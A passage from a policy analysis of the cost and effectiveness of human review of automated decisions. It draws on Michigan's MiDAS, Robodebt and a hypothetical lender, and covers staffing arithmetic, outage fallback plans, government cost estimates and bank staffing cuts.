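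Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar flaw. It calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over fortnights, and a person using the same method would have calculated the same debts.

The employee would have done much better if the agency had asked her to apply the law instead of the software's instructions. The final review was about whether each overpaid claimant had attempted to commit fraud, which requires intent. An unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of intent, because the letter may have gone to an old address, or the claimant may have found a job and stopped opening the agency's mail. If the employee had been required to write down her evidence of intent, she would often have seen that she had none, even with only the same file as the software.

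A small sample would then have been enough. If she had noticed only a fifth of the errors that the state later found in purely automated cases, she would have disagreed with the software on 17% of the files, and a random sample of 25 files would have had a 99% chance of containing at least one disagreement. The agency could have checked a sample like this in the first weeks of a system that went on making fraud findings for 22 months.

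An institution that compares people with software therefore has to decide what rules the people should apply. Reviewers should follow the policy to the letter if the aim is to check whether the programmers implemented it correctly. To check whether the policy itself is lawful, they need the statute and probably a lawyer. Most of Michigan's errors came from unlawful policy, so a test of the programming alone would have missed them.

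At Uber, a second decision from the same data would have caught even less, as far as anyone can tell. A person who calculates a driver's average rating will get the same number as the software. She can't tell from the average whether the rating is unfair, perhaps because passengers blamed the driver for traffic, so the drivers mainly needed someone to hear their side. A second decision would help only if the software had mixed up two drivers or applied the wrong threshold, and the regulators' public statements don't mention such faults.

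### What cases of failure leave out

These cases became public because something went wrong and somebody with influence pursued it, so they can't show how often human checks fail in ordinary practice. An insurer whose reviewers approve everything unread will rarely be investigated if its software happens to be accurate. A lender whose reviewers catch most of its software's mistakes will rarely be investigated either.

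Collecting more scandals wouldn't show whether weak human checks cause them. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch child benefit scandal together as examples of the harm that automated decisions can do. Suppose a researcher assembled 20 such cases and found that the human check was missing or nominal in 16 of them. If 80% of all automated systems have checks that weak, scandals are no more common among those systems than among the rest. The researcher would need to know how many systems with weak checks never caused a scandal, and how many with strong checks did.

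The cases also can't show that a human check would have prevented the harm. Michigan's investigators were involved in 22,589 findings, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. It published no comparable review of fraud findings from before MiDAS, so the figures don't show whether its staff had been more accurate without the software.

Within a single programme, a full review like Michigan's is much more informative than a lawsuit because it covers people who never complained. But Michigan did its review only after the programme had failed. For the SNAP reviews of food benefits, states must draw samples every month, whether or not anyone suspects an error.

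## What manual review and fallback cost, and how long they take

Staff time is the main cost of any human check, so the cost depends mostly on how many cases people review and how long each one takes. Michigan's unemployment agency had to recheck 62,784 fraud findings after its software failed. If each had taken half an hour, 50 people would have needed about 97 working days.

### Staff for 10,000 decisions a day

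The figures here for the hypothetical lender, including its 10,000 applications a day, are illustrative. An officer needs 30 minutes to decide an application from the file and has 6.5 hours a day for this work after breaks and meetings, so she can decide 13 a day.

| What people decide | Cases a day | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Objections from 2% of 4,000 refused applicants | 80 | about 6 |
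| A random 1% of applications | 100 | about 8 |
| A random 10% of applications | 1,000 | about 77 |
| Every application | 10,000 | about 770 |

Having people decide every case in parallel with the software takes as many staff as having no software. Reviewing cases only on request costs little even at this volume, which weakens the case for Brazil's veto.

These numbers are a little too low, because someone also has to settle the disagreements. If officers and software disagree on 6.8% of files, as in the earlier example, a daily sample of 100 produces about seven disagreements. An adjudicator who spent an hour on each of them and on three of the agreements would add ten hours of work a day, enough for one and a half people. If staff work 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the lender needs about 11 people on its payroll to run the 1% sample, and would need more than 1,000 to process every case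 in parallel.

The number of officers needed depends heavily on the time per case. The lender would need 385 officers to decide every case at 15 minutes each, and almost 3,100 at two hours each, which might allow for calls to the applicant and her employer.

### A day without the software

Suppose the lender employs 50 people who can decide applications by hand, and its software stops for one day. They decide 650 applications that day, leaving 9,350. Clearing that backlog would take them more than 14 further working days, even if no new applications arrived.

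If the lender's software comes back the next morning and the applications are intact, it can probably clear the backlog within minutes. During a short outage, the lender may therefore need people mainly for applicants who can't wait a day, such as someone who has to complete a house purchase that afternoon.

A fault in the software's judgement is much worse than a power cut. Galletti and Goldman, in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, point out that a system may still be running when risk or compliance staff suspend it because they no longer trust its output. The lender then can't use it to clear the backlog until someone has found the fault and tested the repair. If that takes 20 working days, 200,000 applications arrive and the 50 officers decide 13,000 of them. The remaining 187,000 would take them another 288 working days, more than a year.

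The lender could instead promise its customers a deadline and work out the staff it needs to meet it. To decide one lost day's applications by hand within five working days, counting the day of the outage, it would need about 154 officers. They would also have to be free of other work, because the software would be handling new applications again but not the officers' other duties.

Keeping enough people to fully replace the automated system would be prohibitively expensive, because the lender would be paying 720 extra officers to wait for a failure that might happen once a year. Any realistic fallback plan therefore has to accept that most applicants will wait or get a cruder decision.

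### What governments have estimated

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment for the 2025 act, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), gives one of the few official cost figures for human review of automated decisions. The figure concerns the police.

Police software may, for example, match someone to a watchlist of potential suspects. Under the old rules, if the software alone made a decision with an adverse legal effect, the police had to tell the person, which could alert a suspect. They could avoid this by involving an officer in the decision, but they complained that this might take so long that it would be too late to act. Where notifying the suspect would cause specified kinds of harm, such as obstructing an investigation, the act lets the police proceed without doing so, provided a person reviews the decision afterwards, as soon as is reasonably practicable.

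The Home Office, which did this part of the analysis, asked London's Metropolitan Police how many such cases it had and how long a review would take. It then scaled the answers up to the whole country.

| Estimate | Reviews a year | Minutes per review | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 1 | £60 |
| Central | 810 | 15 | £4,200 |
| High | 2,000 | 30 | £20,700 |

The hourly cost is £20.66, including the employer's non-wage costs. The high estimate is 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. The one-minute reviews would involve comparing two records to see whether they belong to the same person, while the longer ones would involve several pieces of intelligence.

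The total is small because there are few cases. The lender's 1% sample would exceed the central estimate of 810 reviews within nine working days. At £20.66 an hour, a half-hour review costs £10.33, so the sample would cost about £258,000 over 250 working days, and deciding every application manually would cost about £25.8 million. These figures exclude adjudication, managers and office space. The Home Office based its hourly rate on police staff pay, and a loan officer may earn more or less.

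At the same rate, checking 753 files, enough to estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, would cost about £7,800 before adjudication. Halving the margin of error would raise this to about £31,100. For a lender of this size, the cost is not a good reason to leave its software's error rate unmeasured.

Finding individual errors costs more. If 2% of decisions are wrong and officers catch every one, the lender spends about £517 on reviews for each error it finds. That may be worth paying for a mortgage but is too much for a £300 loan.

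The department expects the act's AI reforms to save businesses between £0.7 million and £19.4 million a year, with a central estimate of £7 million, nearly all of it from lower spending on legal advice. It assumed that 13% of the roughly 835,000 businesses using AI with personal data find the regulator's guidance unclear, that each of these spends £1,278 a year on legal advice, and that the reforms would cut this spending by 5%. The calculation does not include employees who review decisions. A firm that automates more because the law is looser must still provide human intervention, so it may spend what it saves on legal advice on reviewers instead.

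California's estimates are much larger and even less informative about human review. When the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assessed an earlier draft of its rules, it had no data on how many companies used automated decision technology for the purposes it wanted to regulate, so it calculated costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the businesses covered by the state's privacy act, or 13,082 to 52,326 businesses.

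According to CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, a report it commissioned from Capitol Matrix Consulting found that the agency had drastically underestimated the cost to businesses. The agency later changed the rules, and its projected ten-year cost fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The chamber's criticism therefore applies to a draft that never took effect. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the criticism may still be right about that draft.

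The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which accompanies the final rules, estimates that a typical business would have initial costs of $6,058 to $65,312 and ongoing costs of $20,431 a year. The "typical" ongoing cost is not an average across all 52,326 businesses the rules cover, because at $20,431 a year each, their costs over ten years would total about $10.7 billion, more than twice the agency's own figure.

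These costs also include cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, and the statement doesn't give a separate figure for human appeals. The agency expects $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but the benefit it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, which has little to do with letting someone appeal against a refused loan. The totals therefore provide little evidence for or against human review.

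### Time limits and queues

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a firm has one month to tell someone what it has done about a request for human intervention, and it can take two more if the request is complex or the firm has received many. An applicant whose lender takes the full month may well lose the flat or car she wanted to buy. In the UK, firms must acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and resolve it without undue delay, according to the National Law Review.

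A lender that is only slightly short of staff can miss even these limits, though its reviewers work quickly and well. Suppose 80 refused applicants object every working day, but the lender has four reviewers instead of the six or so it needs. Together they decide 52 cases a day, so the queue grows by 28 a day. After eight weeks, 1,120 people are waiting, and someone who objects that day will wait about 21 working days, or roughly a month.

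Demand for review could also rise. In a 2021 ICO survey cited by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 37% of respondents said they knew nothing about their right not to be subject to automated decisions. If clearer refusal letters raised the share of refused applicants who object from 2% to 10%, the lender would need about 31 reviewers. The lender therefore has a financial reason to keep its refusal letters vague, and regulators should bear this in mind when they read those letters.

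Published waiting times for reviews of automated decisions are hard to find. The UK assessment includes some for a related task, answering people who ask for the data an organisation holds on them. Northern Ireland's courts service received only 60 such requests in 2019, but it answered complex ones an average of two to six weeks after the one-month limit. The relevant court documents ranged from 300 to 3,000 pages. The Crown Prosecution Service also missed the deadline in one fraud case, where it had more than 100,000 pages to go through.

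Loan files are much shorter, so these delays don't predict how long a lender would take, but they show that a low number of requests doesn't guarantee a quick answer. A lender that plans for an average of 30 minutes should expect a few cases, such as that of a self-employed applicant with three companies, to take a day or more.

Slow reviews can be expensive too. The department put the cost of responding to a legal complaint about data use at £913, as much as 88 half-hour reviews. It based this figure on the average cost of an ICO investigation in 2016–17, so it reflects the regulator's costs rather than a firm's. Even so, if a lender saves £10 by skipping a review and then receives a formal complaint, the complaint will probably cost it more than it saved.

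### Fewer staff and less practice

Banks are planning to employ fewer of the people who could do this work. HSBC is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs because it assumes AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices, according to *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in The Business Times. Standard Chartered intends to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and Nordea intends to cut up to 1,500 jobs.

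In the same story, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, asks for more human checking. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said people should check the results when a bank uses AI for credit assessments. She wants these checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui acknowledged that banks could already fully automate some compliance tasks, such as verifying customers' identities, but said they should keep at least some human oversight.

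These were remarks in an interview, not a new rule, and they left open how many cases a person should check. Suppose the lender's process has four stages: reading the payslip, verifying identity, calculating the score and drafting the decision. If a person spends five minutes on each stage of every application, the lender needs about 513 people. It needs about five if staff check only a random 1% of applications this way. After very deep job cuts, a bank could still check 1% of applications, but not all of them.

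Checking at several points, rather than once at the end, lets a person catch a misread payslip before the wrong income reaches the finished file.

The planned cuts and the EBA's wishes therefore don't necessarily conflict. The announced figures cover many kinds of work and don't show how many of the people leaving know how to assess a loan. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation, an industry lobby group, expects labour shortages and strong unions to push European banks towards retraining staff. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, a fuller version of the same story, he also warns that tighter oversight may raise banks' costs. It probably will, since every hour of checking reduces the saving from automation, but the reduction is small if staff check only 1% of cases.

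The larger danger is to fallback. A lender that has gone from 770 loan officers to 50 has lost about 94% of its manual capacity, and it can't hire and train replacements during an outage. Banks have also removed or reduced their older manual routes as they rebuilt their processes around AI. Galletti and Goldman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubt that banks' written plans would work at scale with today's staff and skills. They raise this as a question for boards to test and offer no results from real outages or exercises, so their article gives reason to investigate the problem but doesn't prove it exists.

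*Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which employs Duffus and May and sells compliance services to banks. About 72% said they felt least prepared either to report AI failures to regulators or to shut down a faulty model. Because the figure combines two answers, it doesn't show how many respondents lacked a workable shutdown plan.

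The 50 remaining officers may also be out of practice. If they need 45 minutes for a file instead of 30, they will decide only 433 applications on the day of the outage, and clearing the backlog will take 22 working days instead of 14. They may make more mistakes, and nobody will notice if there is no software result to compare with theirs.

A lender can reduce this risk at almost no extra cost by spreading its random sample across all its officers. If 50 officers each decide two of the 100 daily files, the work takes 50 hours a day in total, the same as if eight specialists decided them all. With the specialists, only those eight would stay in practice.

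It is uncertain whether two files a day are enough. The lender can find out by switching off the software's output for a few officers for a full day, timing them and having someone else check their decisions. The test should use ordinary files, including the messy ones, because an officer who can quickly approve a salaried applicant with no debts may not be able to handle a self-employed applicant with three companies.

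### Cheaper ways to check cases and keep lending

Because full manual replacement is unaffordable, Duffus and May suggest that banks decide in advance whether to rely on manual processing, fallback rules, reduced services or an alternative system. They argue that a bank effectively has no kill switch if its managers won't stop a faulty model because too much business would stop with it. A cheap fallback can therefore be valuable even if it is fairly bad, because it makes managers more willing to switch the model off.

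For everyday checking, the most obvious saving comes from concentrating on risky files. In the earlier example, the software was wrong on 11% of the 1,000 applications near the 35% limit and on 1% of the other 9,000. The lender needs 77 officers to check the files near the limit, which contain 110 of the day's 200 errors. It would need another 692 to check the other files for the remaining 90. At £20.66 an hour, checking costs about £94 per error near the limit and £1,033 per error elsewhere.

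This saving means that nobody looks for the other 90 errors, or for a mistyped income in a file that seems clear-cut, so the lender should still check some files at random. Adding 100 a day would take only eight more officers.

During an outage, the lender can use a similar ranking to decide who gets one of the 650 places for manual review. It could put applicants with a deadline first, but it would need to ask for proof, because other applicants will also claim to have deadlines once they learn about the rule.

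Simplified rules let the same staff decide many more cases. Suppose officers approve only small loans to applicants with no missed payments and verified repayments below 25% of income, and leave everyone else in the queue. If each file takes five minutes, 50 officers can review 3,900 a day instead of 650. The emergency rule can't cause wrongful refusals because officers don't refuse anyone under it.

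The emergency rule can cause wrong approvals, though, because officers no longer check everything the full assessment covers. If 6% of these borrowers default instead of 4%, 3,900 approvals produce 78 extra defaults. A low cap on loan size would limit the loss. An EU lender still has to assess whether each borrower is likely to repay, which limits how far it can simplify the rule. If it puts the rule in a spreadsheet that approves or refuses people by itself, the spreadsheet is another automated decision system, and the lender has the same duty to offer human review.

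A second automated system can handle all 10,000 applications. The cheapest option is the software's previous version, which the lender can restore if an update goes wrong. Someone has to keep it working, update its rules and credit bureau connections, and test it from time to time. A bank that doesn't maintain its old system for two years may discover during an outage that it still applies an outdated interest rate or lending limit.

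The lender mainly gives up independence, because two models often make the same mistakes and usually use the same data. A second product from the same vendor may also fail at the same time as the first. Duffus and May add that the vendor often has the power to take a model offline, so a bank may be unable to switch from one system to the other unless its contract gives it that right.

The lender can also stop making decisions until the software is back. This takes almost no staff time and avoids hasty mistakes, but its effect on people depends on what happens to them in the meantime. A loan applicant goes without the money while she waits, whereas a driver whose account a platform was about to block can keep working. When Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, the delay likewise protected the people under suspicion.

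Fraud detection is harder to pause safely. Galletti and Goldman note that a bank whose fraud checks stall may suffer higher losses. The bank can hold every payment until someone reviews it, which would leave honest customers unable to pay their rent, or let every payment through and accept the fraud. It could reasonably let small payments through and hold large ones for staff to review, but it would have to set the threshold before the outage, based on how many payments staff can check in a day.
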